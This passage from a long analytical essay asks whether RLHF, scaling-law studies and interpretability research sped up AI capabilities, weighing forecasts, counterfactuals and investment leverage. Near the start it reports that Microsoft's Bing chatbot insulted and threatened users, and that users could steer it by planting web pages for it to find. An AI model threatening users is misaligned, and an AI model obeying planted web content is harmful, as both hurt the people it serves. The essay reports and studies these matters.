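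In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that soon insulted and threatened users. Another commenter, Gwern, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as a test of the disagreement, because supervised training seemed to have produced something Microsoft couldn't sell. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix the chatbot with more supervised training alone, it would still fail much worse than ChatGPT.

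One commenter replied that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. The Bing chatbot kept repeating itself, which earlier models without RLHF did not do. Gwern added that Bing could search the web, so users could steer it by planting pages for it to find. The commenters were also guessing about how Microsoft had trained it. Bing is some evidence that releasing a chatbot without RLHF was risky, but it doesn't show that a competent team would have failed without it. A proper test would have been to give two teams the same model and budget, let only one use RLHF, and expose both chatbots to hostile users.

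LIMA and the InstructGPT comparison suggest that a good chatbot could have been built in 2022 with supervised fine-tuning alone, and that it would have been somewhat worse than ChatGPT. Neither experiment can show whether it would still have attracted 100 million users, because that would have depended on how the public responded.

### Whether someone else would have built it

Christiano also thought someone else would probably have developed RLHF. Schulman's team specialised in reinforcement learning, and Christiano thought it would have turned to language models after GPT-3 and tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and wouldn't have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted that this argument would have stopped Schulman, who liked to make useful things.

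Schulman's team was not a very independent route to RLHF. He and Christiano co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, and his colleagues at the company had been developing RLHF since 2017. He might well have thought of it alone, but his work on it there is little evidence that he would have.

Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at other companies with no connection to Christiano. He didn't count Anthropic, where many staff had come from OpenAI. The 2019 paper gives Christiano some support. Ziegler and colleagues describe concurrent work by Florian Böhm and others, who had also trained a reward model on human ratings of summaries and then used reinforcement learning. Natasha Jaques and colleagues had used people's reactions to train a dialogue system, and OpenAI adopted their penalty for keeping a model close to its starting point. So the main components existed outside OpenAI by 2019. But Böhm's group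 had ratings of only about 2,500 summaries, and the 2020 results required OpenAI's larger models and tens of thousands of comparisons.

Google might also have produced a popular chatbot. TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a summary of Schulman's interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, mentions that Google had already built the chatbots Meena and LaMDA. People used them more for fun than for practical work such as rewriting code. According to one commenter in the 2023 discussion, the early 2022 version of LaMDA had no RLHF. Google therefore had much of what it needed for a public chatbot, with or without Christiano's work, but hadn't released one as successful as ChatGPT.

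According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, Schulman later said that, with full hindsight, a few people could have built something at the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If he is right, the whole industry missed a very valuable product for three or four years. That counts against the argument that companies would already have been working on RLHF if it were valuable. It also weakens the assumption that someone else would have produced ChatGPT within a few months.

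It seems very likely that somebody would have trained language models on human preferences by the mid-2020s. The method was cheap, academics were already using it, and every company with a chatbot had reason to want it. Without the work at OpenAI, a delay of six months or two years is plausible, though the record doesn't show how long it would have been. AI as a whole would have been delayed far less, since supervised training could have produced much of the same improvement.

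### Whether the leverage reached a hundredfold

We can check whether RLHF reached Cotra's threshold of about $100 of AI investment per dollar of alignment work by comparing Habryka's $10 billion with what the research might have cost.

OpenAI hasn't published its total spending on RLHF, but individual experiments were cheap. The reinforcement learning for the largest 2020 summarisation model took about 320 GPU-days, or roughly $20,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. Salaries would have cost far more. If OpenAI employed ten people on RLHF for five years at $600,000 each per year, including overheads, and spent another $10 million on computing and contractors, the total would be $40 million.

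| Share of the $10 billion that depended on RLHF research | Extra investment | Investment per dollar of research |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $10 billion | $250 |
| Half | $5 billion | $125 |
| Two fifths | $4 billion | $100 |
| A tenth | $1 billion | $25 |

If Habryka was right to credit RLHF with half of ChatGPT's effect, and nobody else would have supplied a substitute in time, the research brought in more than $100 for each dollar spent on it. If a supervised chatbot would have attracted most of the same money, the return was well below $100 per dollar. Doubling the assumed cost to $80 million would halve every figure in the last column.

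Cotra's threshold of $100 also doesn't match Habryka's estimate. She compared alignment work with AI spending of tens of billions of dollars a year, while he counted $200 billion to $500 billion. With $300 million of alignment work, his total would raise the threshold to between about $670 and $1,700, which RLHF wouldn't reach even with full credit. But if the new money was three to five times as dangerous as ordinary AI spending, as Habryka thought, the threshold falls to between about $130 and $560.

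So hundredfold leverage, which Cotra considered unlikely for a typical project, is quite plausible for this one. Whether RLHF did more harm than good still depends on how the money was spent and on how much RLHF helped with safety, which Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about.

### Scoring the forecasts

No recorded forecast from before ChatGPT gave a probability that RLHF would have a large commercial effect by a certain date, so we can't calculate a Brier score. We can still judge how well the forecasts predicted the effect's direction, size and date, and how it would come about.

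| Forecast | Direction | Route | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Right | Better dialogue: right | None given | None given |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Right | Wide use and automation: partly right | None given | None given |
| Critch, 2020 | Right | Products people want: right | None given | 2020s and 2030s: right but very broad |
| Cotra, 2021 | Right, as a risk | Demonstrations that excite investors: right | Over $100 per dollar unlikely: in doubt | None given |
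| Christiano, 2021 | Right, as a risk | Profit from the techniques: right | Less plausible than four other ways of doing harm: unresolved | None given |
| Hendrycks and Woodside, 2022 | Right | Greater ability: depends on the measure | Commercial effect of looking safe "very small": doubtful | None given |

The forecasters predicted the direction of the effect well, which was the easy part, but they also did surprisingly well at predicting how it would come about. Between one and two years before ChatGPT, Critch, Cotra and Christiano all described ways that RLHF could make or attract money. This is strong evidence against the claim that nobody could have foreseen the commercial effect.

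The size of the effect was much harder to forecast. Only Cotra gave a figure we can compare with anything, and the comparison depends on guesses about what would have happened without RLHF. Christiano's low ranking could still be right if the whole effect was a few days. Habryka's warning that RLHF would help companies sell AI isn't in the table because the evidence for it is his own recollection.

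The forecasts were weakest on dates. The most precise date came from Christiano, who planned to finish a language version by mid-2018 and missed that deadline even though he was running the project. By late 2020, there was good reason to expect companies to adopt RLHF, given Critch's argument about products and the finding that human feedback helped more than a tenfold increase in model size. But this evidence gave no good reason to expect the public to notice in November 2022.

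## Scaling studies: what their authors and readers expected

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the source of the best-known scaling law, measured how a language model's error depends on its size, its data and the computation used to train it. Jared Kaplan of Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI led the work with Sam McCandlish, and Dario Amodei guided it. They wanted equations that would predict performance and show developers how to divide a fixed amount of computation. They did not present the work as safety research, and neither the introduction nor the discussion mentions safety. It is therefore less clearly safety research than preference learning, which Christiano and his colleagues presented as such from the start.

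The case for counting Kaplan and colleagues' scaling paper as safety research rests mostly on who was involved. They thanked Christiano and Cotra, among others, for discussions and feedback. Open Philanthropy partly funded Kaplan's work on a follow-up, *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). Gwern's newsletter *January 2021 News* (2021) lists Amodei, McCandlish and two of their co-authors among a group leaving OpenAI. They later founded Anthropic, which describes safety as its purpose.

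Amodei had given a safety reason for a related study. In "AI and Compute" (2018), he and Danny Hernandez reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. They argued that capabilities might grow fast enough to justify starting work on safety and misuse immediately.

The safety reasons for studying scaling laws themselves appear in later accounts. Chris Olah, another Anthropic founder, gave one in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He hoped for "scaling laws for safety", which would describe how well a model does what people want as a function of its size and how much it is trained to do so. Researchers could then reason about models too large for anyone to build yet, instead of always trying to catch up with new ones. He mentioned the "capabilities implications" separately.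 In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI also said that predicting capabilities was important for safety.

These are good reasons, and some of the team may well have had them in mind in 2020. But the paper's stated aims were to understand language models and train them more efficiently, so it is probably better described as capabilities research by people who cared about safety.

### The law for computation

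At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Kaplan and colleagues measured a model's error by its loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14 percent.

They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along smooth curves. If a developer has plenty of data and chooses the best model size for the budget, the loss is

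L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

where C is the computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.891, a cut of about 11 percent. The paper also gives the best model size as roughly 1.3 billion × C^0.73 parameters.

| Computation (petaflop/s-days) | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the right token | Best model size (parameters) |
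|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% | 1.3 billion |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% | 7 billion |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12% | 37 billion |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% | 200 billion |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 19% | 1.1 trillion |

Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computation. That hardly seems worthwhile unless small reductions in loss go with large gains in what a model can do. Kaplan and colleagues thought this was possible. They compared it to economic growth, whose steady rate doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it, and said researchers still had to check whether lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks.

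GPT-3 supplied the evidence four months later. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts its loss at about half of GPT-2's, but seems to compare a GPT-2 figure in bits with a GPT-3 figure in natural-logarithm units. In the same units, the loss fell by roughly a quarter, from about 2.3 to 1.7. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, rose from 4 to 15 percent without examples in the prompt, and GPT-3 reached 30 percent with some. The scaling law predicted the fall in loss but did not cover accuracy on the questions.

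### From a gamble to a purchase

With a scaling law, a company can better predict how well a large model will perform before paying to train it. In an invented example, a training run costs $10 million, and a good result would be worth $15 million and a bad one nothing. The manager thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the model will disappoint, so the expected profit is 0.6 × 15 − 10 = −$1 million, and the company doesn't train it. The company then spends $100,000 on small models, finds that their losses lie on a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales, and lowers its estimate of that chance to 5 percent. The expected profit is now 0.95 × 15 − 10.1 = $4.15 million, so the company decides to train the large model even though the technology hasn't changed.

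OpenAI applied the law almost immediately. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, that the scaling analysis led them to train "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". One of their smaller models had almost ten times as many parameters as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model, but took about the same computation to train. They trained models of eight sizes, partly to test the law, and found that it held with only small deviations over another hundredfold increase in computation.

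The scaling paper's ten authors all co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that the scaling results had been part of the justification for training GPT-3. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also credits the scaling paper's advice on model size for models such as GPT-3. So the researchers themselves were the first to use their results, and they did so within months, whereas RLHF took about five years to be adopted.

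Some of Kaplan and colleagues' advice was wrong. They recommended spending most of any extra computation on a larger model. With ten times the computation, the model would be about 5 times as large and the training data only about twice as large. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that model and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data, outperformed DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had used about the same computation.

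GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this required about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the same computation would have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Developers who followed the 2020 advice therefore got less for their money than they could have, and their models were more expensive to run. This inefficiency offset some of the spillover for about two years, although the advice also encouraged them to build very large models.

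By 2023, according to its GPT-4 report, OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. If the full run had cost $100 million, and cost were proportional to computation, the largest of those models would have cost about $10,000. By 2025 developers were fitting similar curves to reinforcement learning. A group including researchers at Meta used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such experiments and predicted the final result of a long run from its early part.

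### Expectations on the record

Kaplan and colleagues forecast where their own law would fail. Their formulas implied that, with enough computation, the loss would fall below what the slowly growing supply of training data should allow. They estimated that this contradiction would appear at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, though they thought either figure could be ten times too high or too low. They called this point "many orders of magnitude away", but by May GPT-3 had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, more than a third of the central estimate. Since the same people were building GPT-3, they may have known how soon they would reach that point. A reader who relied on the paper would have expected it to take much longer.

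Some readers quickly understood the paper's implications. Gwern's *January 2020 News* (2020) described language models as "nowhere near saturation" and added "onwards to GPT-3?" The same issue used the paper to argue that Google's chatbot Meena should have been much larger and trained for less time, advice that was available to Google the month the paper appeared.

In Shah's Alignment Newsletter, a contributor named Nicholas wrote that the paper made him "very optimistic about improvements in language modelling". He was wary of drawing conclusions about AGI (AI with general, human-like abilities) or even about other narrow fields. In his comment, he didn't discuss whether the paper would speed up AI or whether that would be bad.

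Brown and colleagues disagreed with researchers who had recently written that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". But they expected that training models purely to predict text would eventually hit limits, and suggested learning from human feedback as one remedy. In their section on broader impacts, they covered misuse, bias and energy use. They didn't discuss whether GPT-3 would prompt other companies to build larger models.

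Many experts were still taking in the scaling paper's result nine months later. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises a workshop that OpenAI held with Stanford and other universities in October 2020. One of the topics was the "surprising impact of scale on model capabilities".

Gwern was surprised too, having expected the curves to bend by about 100 billion parameters, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*. When they didn't, Gwern expected models 100 to 1,000 times larger, and thought that trillions of parameters might cost only $10 million to $100 million. The essay was much less accurate about how people would react. It said it was unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophies, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Further on, Gwern asks whether GPT-3 will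 start one, and an editor's note from October 2025 answers "Roughly, yes". Gwern has revised the essay since 2020, so some of its better predictions could be later additions, but Gwern would not have added the mistaken one afterwards.

In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez warned against confidence that the growth in computation would stop soon. If the computation used in the largest training runs had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system of October 2017, it would have grown more than 500-fold by May 2020. GPT-3 used only about twice what OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero.

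| Forecast | Direction | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI and Compute", 2018 | Larger training runs: right | Doubling every 3.4 months: much too fast | "Short term" only |
| Kaplan and colleagues, January 2020 | Larger models perform better: right | Loss: right over a further hundredfold increase in computation | None given, but the limit was closer than it sounded |
| *January 2020 News* | A larger successor to GPT-2: right | None given | None given |
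| Alignment Newsletter, early 2020 | Better language models: right | None given | None given |
| Brown and colleagues, May 2020 | More gains from scale, then limits: broadly right | None given | None given |
| *The Scaling Hypothesis*, 2020 | More scaling: right. Arms race unlikely: wrong | 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3: about right for computation | Loosely, the 2020s |

The size of the technical improvement from scaling was predictable, and the predictions of loss were better than any made for RLHF. But the spillover depended on how much more companies would spend once they had seen the curves, which people underestimated. Only Gwern's essay considered this directly, and it concluded that companies would mostly carry on as before. With preference learning, several people had described how the method would make money, but they couldn't say how much it would improve the models.

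A funder in 2020 could have asked a forecaster how likely it was that three companies outside OpenAI would train a language model larger than GPT-3 by the end of 2022. The forecaster could have answered without knowing which new abilities would appear, and by mid-2020 would have had a good deal of evidence to use.

### Whether someone else would have found the laws

Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published power laws more than two years before OpenAI did. Hestness, Narang and colleagues used about 50 years of GPU time to measure how error fell with more data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). Their motives were commercial. They wanted to direct development towards "the most valuable product improvements", and they pointed out that the curves could show how much computation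 a given accuracy would require.

The results of Hestness and colleagues made language modeling look unpromising. Ten times as much data roughly halved the errors in speech recognition, but cut the loss of a word-predicting language model by only 14 percent. They concluded that language models would need far more data to improve much, and suggested looking for ways to improve on the power law. OpenAI built a bigger model after seeing similarly shallow curves.

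The practical advice also differed. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that the best model size grew as about the 0.7 power of the data, so a model ten times as large would need about 27 times as much data. Kaplan and colleagues thought about 5.5 times as much data would be enough to avoid overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new text. If developers had relied on the Baidu figures, they might have put more effort into collecting data, which is closer to what DeepMind recommended in 2022.

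Baidu's discovery was partly connected to OpenAI's. Hestness and colleagues cite a 2016 speech recognition paper that had already found a power law for data. Its first author was Amodei, then at Baidu. This link makes the two discoveries weaker evidence that others would have found the laws anyway. But it also means part of the idea came from ordinary product research, before the OpenAI work began.

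Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues published *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) four months before the OpenAI paper by Kaplan and colleagues. Their funders included the US National Science Foundation, the US Air Force and a university fellowship. They found that error followed smooth laws as data and model size changed, in both language and image recognition. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the predictions were similar to their own and said the paper had appeared after they finished their work. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) describes how earlier studies had shown that larger networks did better without giving a formula for how much better. By late 2019, at least two groups were working on such a formula.

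As Shah noted in the Alignment Newsletter, Rosenfeld's team held computation fixed, so they had no law for it. OpenAI's main addition was therefore the law for computation, and advice on how to allocate it. Two of the three laws were already published, and someone else would probably have found the third within a year or two, so the formula's counterfactual contribution looks small.

The decision to act on the scaling results was harder to replace than the results themselves. Baidu had scaling curves in 2017 but didn't build a model like GPT-3 in the next two years. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that Google and DeepMind had the hardware, money and people, but didn't believe that making models larger would be enough. It reports that on 26 October 2020, 152 days after the GPT-3 announcement, nobody else had published a comparable language model larger than Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter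 Turing-NLG.

As a rough estimate, GPT-3 arrived about nine months sooner as a result. Brown and colleagues list the sizes of earlier models, which grew from 1.5 billion parameters (GPT-2, February 2019) to 17 billion (Turing-NLG, February 2020). Another year at that rate would have led to about 190 billion parameters in early 2021, about nine months after GPT-3. Microsoft was already working toward models of that size. The same issue of the Alignment Newsletter covered the company's new software for training models with more than 100 billion parameters.

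A delay of nine months may be too short an estimate, because GPT-2 was also an OpenAI model and the trend would have been slower without it. In 2021 several companies announced models as large as GPT-3, including a 530-billion-parameter one from Microsoft and Nvidia, but they had GPT-3 as an example. If OpenAI had not decided to build GPT-3, a delay of one or two years seems plausible. As with RLHF, the delay to AI as a whole would have been shorter. Even so, the decision to train GPT-3 had a larger effect than the study's formula alone could have had.

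### Building larger models to study safety

In 2023, Christiano similarly thought the best argument that safety-minded people had done harm was their involvement in training language models, "not the RLHF stuff". This charge is stronger than the one about RLHF partly because those people were trying to make models more capable, so nobody needed to forecast a side effect.

The main defence is that researchers need large models to study the problems that large models will have. Anthropic argued in 2023 that many serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. GPT-3 gives this defence some support, because Brown and colleagues found that the benefit of including examples in a prompt often grew with model size. Someone who studied only small models could have missed how important such examples would become. Christiano's own research also supports it, since he had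 expected certain ways of using AI to help people supervise AI to start working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and later said he had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

Christiano nevertheless opposed scaling up faster for the sake of safety research. He argued that it affects capabilities more than ordinary safety work does, because the project deliberately improves them. He also argued that most of the safety research a larger model makes possible could still be done when somebody else builds one, and that researchers tend to overvalue being first to do the easy parts. In the meantime, they could do work that suits existing models, design experiments that detect problems sooner, and prepare for the next generation of models. He didn't think the matter was close to settled, but found OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments on the other side unpersuasive.

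The benefit of building early depends on whether everyone else speeds up too. Suppose a model good enough for useful safety experiments would normally arrive in 2025, and dangerous AI in 2035. A company that builds that model in 2023 gives its researchers 12 years with it instead of 10, provided nothing else changes. If its success leads competitors to bring their plans forward by two years, dangerous AI arrives in 2033. The researchers still have 10 years with a suitable model, but everyone else has two fewer years for theory, regulation and other work that doesn't need such a model.

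A company can reduce this risk by keeping quiet. Christiano praised Anthropic for training a chatbot much like ChatGPT and using it for research without publicity, even though Anthropic believed that demonstrations would help it raise money. OpenAI, by contrast, published its scaling laws and described GPT-3 in detail. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the most important secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built at all. Anyone hoping to study large models without starting a race had a similar secret to keep, that making models larger improves them, and the published curves revealed it.

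Christiano also applied his overhang argument to spending, expecting that slowing it now would make it rise faster later. He would rather the first AI able to transform society needed a $10 billion training run than a $1 billion one, presumably because fewer organisations could afford it and the last steps would take longer. This favours letting spending grow, but it is a weaker reason for safety researchers to drive the growth themselves, because companies had their own reasons to pay for larger models once they could predict what those models would achieve.

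## Interpretability: whether understanding models has made them more capable

In 2019 Chris Olah, who then led OpenAI's interpretability team, expected interpretability research to speed up AI somewhat, but thought it was worth doing anyway. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) is Evan Hubinger's summary of Olah's thinking, and Olah confirmed in the comments that it was accurate.

One of Olah's aims was to audit models before release. His team practised with a game in which one researcher tampered with a network, for example by making it label pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another researcher had to find the change by looking inside the network, without seeing any of its mistakes.

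Olah also hoped for what he called deliberate design, in which researchers would work out why a model behaved as it did and change it accordingly. Most machine learning researchers instead tried many changes and kept whatever scored best. If deliberate design worked, it would make AI more capable, so this spillover was part of the plan.

According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, the main uncertainty was whether deliberate design could beat neural architecture search, in which a program automatically tries many designs. If it could, AI would advance faster, but researchers would also get used to understanding what they built, which Olah expected to greatly help alignment. If it couldn't, there would be no speed-up to worry about, and auditing would still be useful.

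In a comment, Olah also predicted "significant returns on interpretability before we see capabilities acceleration". He thought trial and error worked so well that deliberate design was far from competing with it. His best example of a capability gain so far was *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, a 2016 article he had co-written. Image-generating networks often left a faint checkerboard pattern on their pictures, which the article traced to the way the networks enlarged images. It suggested another way to enlarge them. Olah noted that this did less for benchmark scores than for getting networks to do what people intended.

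Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, thought that understanding a particular trained model was great for safety, while understanding why one design works better than another mostly helped capabilities. Olah replied that many people expected knowledge of particular models to lead to better designs. A researcher learns little more from an ordinary experiment than whether the error went up or down, but looking inside the model can suggest where to change it. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, which suggests adding more neurons there. While Olah's team was thinking about this, someone else added many layers, tried a dozen other tweaks and got much better results.

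Olah had also asked machine learning researchers he respected what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all of them wanted to learn from it how to improve their models. He concluded that the field would grow much faster once researchers could use it this way, "but that's also the point at which it helps capabilities".

Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post a year later, had more basic doubts about whether anyone could understand powerful systems. Go programs stronger than AlphaGo had been public for a couple of years, and human players had learned a lot from their moves. But as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside the programs. If he was right, the spillover might stay small because the research didn't work.

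### The 2023 debate over publishing

By 2023 researchers were arguing about whether to publish their findings. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) thought that work which tries to recover the steps a network computes could raise capabilities by producing an improvement directly, by giving someone else an idea, or by making ordinary development faster. They knew of no direct improvements, but they knew of two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's interpretability research had been a core motivation. They thought such research had otherwise led to very few gains.

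Someone else in the online debate went further, claiming the field had almost no spillover and asking for one major advance it had decisively influenced. Someone replied with Hyena, one of the two designs Hobbhahn and Chan had in mind.

Hobbhahn and Chan didn't find the record very reassuring. They suspected that interpretability was too far behind the most advanced models to be useful for anything yet, and that its value for safety and for capabilities would rise together. They also expected a few findings to have most of the impact, so publishing five minor results without harm would be little evidence that publishing a major one would be harmless.

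The researchers they consulted disagreed about how much to worry. Stephen Casper pointed out that techniques for making networks more interpretable often make them perform worse. Neel Nanda thought interpretability had done little for either capabilities or alignment, mostly because "we aren't very good at it". Lucius Bushnaq thought proper alignment probably required understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. He expected anyone who understood them that well to be able to make them much more capable too.

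Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, guessed that the field was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he thought that if it ever succeeded enough to matter, it would yield serious capability improvements "before it saves us". His forecast and Olah's could both be right, although they sound like opposites. Interpretability might help researchers catch a few flaws, later make models more capable, and only after that solve the hardest safety problems.

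A commenter on Soares's post relayed an argument that the spillover should grow because trial and error gets more expensive as models get larger. Suppose a developer wants to test 100 changes, and a tool can identify the ten most promising. Testing only those ten saves $90,000 if each test costs $1,000, and $90 million if each costs $1 million. The argument is weaker when developers can test changes on small models and use scaling laws to predict the results in large ones.

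### A better image classifier

Interpretability had improved one of the best image classifiers ten years before this debate. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, started from the network that had set the record on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Such a network slides small filters across an image to detect simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into textures and objects. Zeiler and Fergus picked one active unit in a layer, set the rest of that layer to zero, and traced the activity back to the pixels to produce a picture of what the unit had responded to. These pictures showed that one unit, which responded to photographs that seemed to have little in common, was detecting the grass in the background.

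The pictures also showed that the filters in the first layer detected very coarse and very fine patterns but few in between, and that the second layer contained distortions because those filters moved across the image four pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and moved them two pixels at a time. The share of photographs whose right label was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from 18.2 to 16.5 percent. A combination of six networks lowered it to 14.8 percent, compared with 16.4 percent for a combination of the earlier networks.

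This is good evidence that looking inside a network can make it more capable. But Zeiler and Fergus were trying to build better classifiers, so the gain was not a spillover from safety research. Someone could also have found the same two changes by trial and error, since filter size and step length are obvious settings to vary.

### Induction heads and associative recall

Anthropic's work on induction heads is a better test because safety was part of the reason for it. Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied why language models get better at predicting a text as they read more of it. They measured this improvement by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token with its loss on the 50th. They wrote that in-context learning matters for safety because it makes a model's behavior after a long text harder to predict.

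Most language models are transformers, which rely on a mechanism called attention. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and draws mainly on the values of the best matches. An induction head is a part of the model that uses attention to continue a pattern. Suppose a story has mentioned "Captain Okafor" once, and the model has just read "Captain" again:

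1. When the model first read "Okafor", an attention head in an earlier layer recorded that the word before it was "Captain".
2. At the second "Captain", the induction head searches for a word with that record.
3. It finds "Okafor" and makes the model more likely to predict it as the next word.

Associative recall is a small test of the same ability. The model reads a sequence such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and has to output "2", because 2 followed the earlier "a". To do this for any letter, it has to store every pair and compare the last letter with all the earlier ones. In a simpler version, the induction head task, there is one marker symbol, and the model only has to recall what came after it.

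### How H3 and Hyena used the recall tests

Attention is expensive for long texts, because doubling the number of tokens roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A state space model avoids this by carrying a memory of fixed size from one token to the next:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the current input, xᵢ the memory and yᵢ the output, and the model learns A, B, C and D in training. By 2022 these models did well on audio but were clearly worse than transformers at language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, gave the recall tests to two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, and to a new design of their own, H3.

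| Design | Correct on the induction head task | Correct on associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 100% |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78% |
| Guessing | 5% | 25% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the existing designs lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular token and comparing tokens across a text. They built H3 to have both. Like attention, it computes a query Q, a key K and a value V for each token, but it combines them differently:

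output = Q × long memory(short memory(K) × V)

In the example above, the short memory holds the last few tokens, so when the model reaches "2" it has a record of the "a" before it. Multiplying that record by the 2 stores the 2 in the long memory, which keeps it for the rest of the sequence. When "a" appears again, multiplying by Q retrieves the 2 as the answer. The amount of computation grows as N log N for a text of N tokens, so going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 takes about 2.2 times as much.

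They then trained several models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text and compared their perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss; lower is better).

| Design | Without attention | With two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

H3 without attention closed 3.0 points of the 3.4-point gap between Gated State Spaces and a standard transformer, which scored 20.6. The recall tests had identified a real weakness, and fixing it improved the score substantially.

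Interpretability deserves much less credit for the gains of the hybrids, which keep two attention layers. The H3 hybrid beat the transformer by 1.0 point, but the Gated State Spaces hybrid beat it by 0.8 points without using the H3 design. About four fifths of the H3 hybrid's advantage was therefore available without the idea that interpretability had inspired.

H3 also had other sources. Fu and colleagues took its general layout from linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation, and they needed a new algorithm to make it run fast on graphics chips. Researchers had tested neural networks on associative recall since at least 2014. Anthropic's research gave Fu and colleagues a reason to think that such a simple test mattered for real language.

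In February 2023 came Hyena, in which Michael Poli and colleagues replaced attention with very long filters and similar multiplications. They reported that a small model matched a transformer while using 20 percent less training computation. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) quotes their acknowledgement that the work "would not have been possible without", among other things, "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers". This is strong evidence that interpretability inspired them, but people are generous in acknowledgements, and we don't know what the same team would have built without it.

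### What became of these designs

The case study concluded that the two papers would probably not shorten AI timelines much, because this type of architecture seemed unlikely to become the state of the art. But it treated them as evidence that a better understanding of AI leads to more capable AI.

In the first reply, Lawrence Chan wrote that researchers had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but as far as he knew, none had contributed to leading models or kept working at larger scale. He didn't think H3 should change anyone's mind much. He added that each case is weak evidence because so few advances last, but one that did could have a very large effect.

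Another commenter thought that interpretability findings would mostly benefit capabilities, because improving capabilities is easier than alignment and more people work on it. Someone replied that this doesn't follow, because if there are already many easy ways to improve a model, one more may add almost nothing, whereas a single workable approach to a hard problem could be extremely valuable. The reply is good, and it applies to H3, which was one of many attempts to reduce the computation needed to process long texts.

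H3 and Hyena did have successful descendants. In December 2023, Tri Dao, who had co-led the H3 work, and Albert Gu introduced Mamba. It simplifies the H3 layer and makes what the model keeps in memory depend on each token it processes. They tested it on an induction head task. AI21, Nvidia and IBM have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with a smaller number of attention layers, and AI21's largest had 398 billion parameters. So at least one design in this family still worked at a much larger scale. The companies with the strongest models don't publish their architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use anything similar.

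Hyena did best in biology. Evo, a 2024 model that reads and writes DNA, uses a mixture of Hyena and attention layers, and Poli was one of its developers. Its successor, Evo 2, has 40 billion parameters and can process a million DNA letters at once. Genomes are extremely long, so a substitute for attention that needs less compute is more useful for modeling them than for a chatbot.

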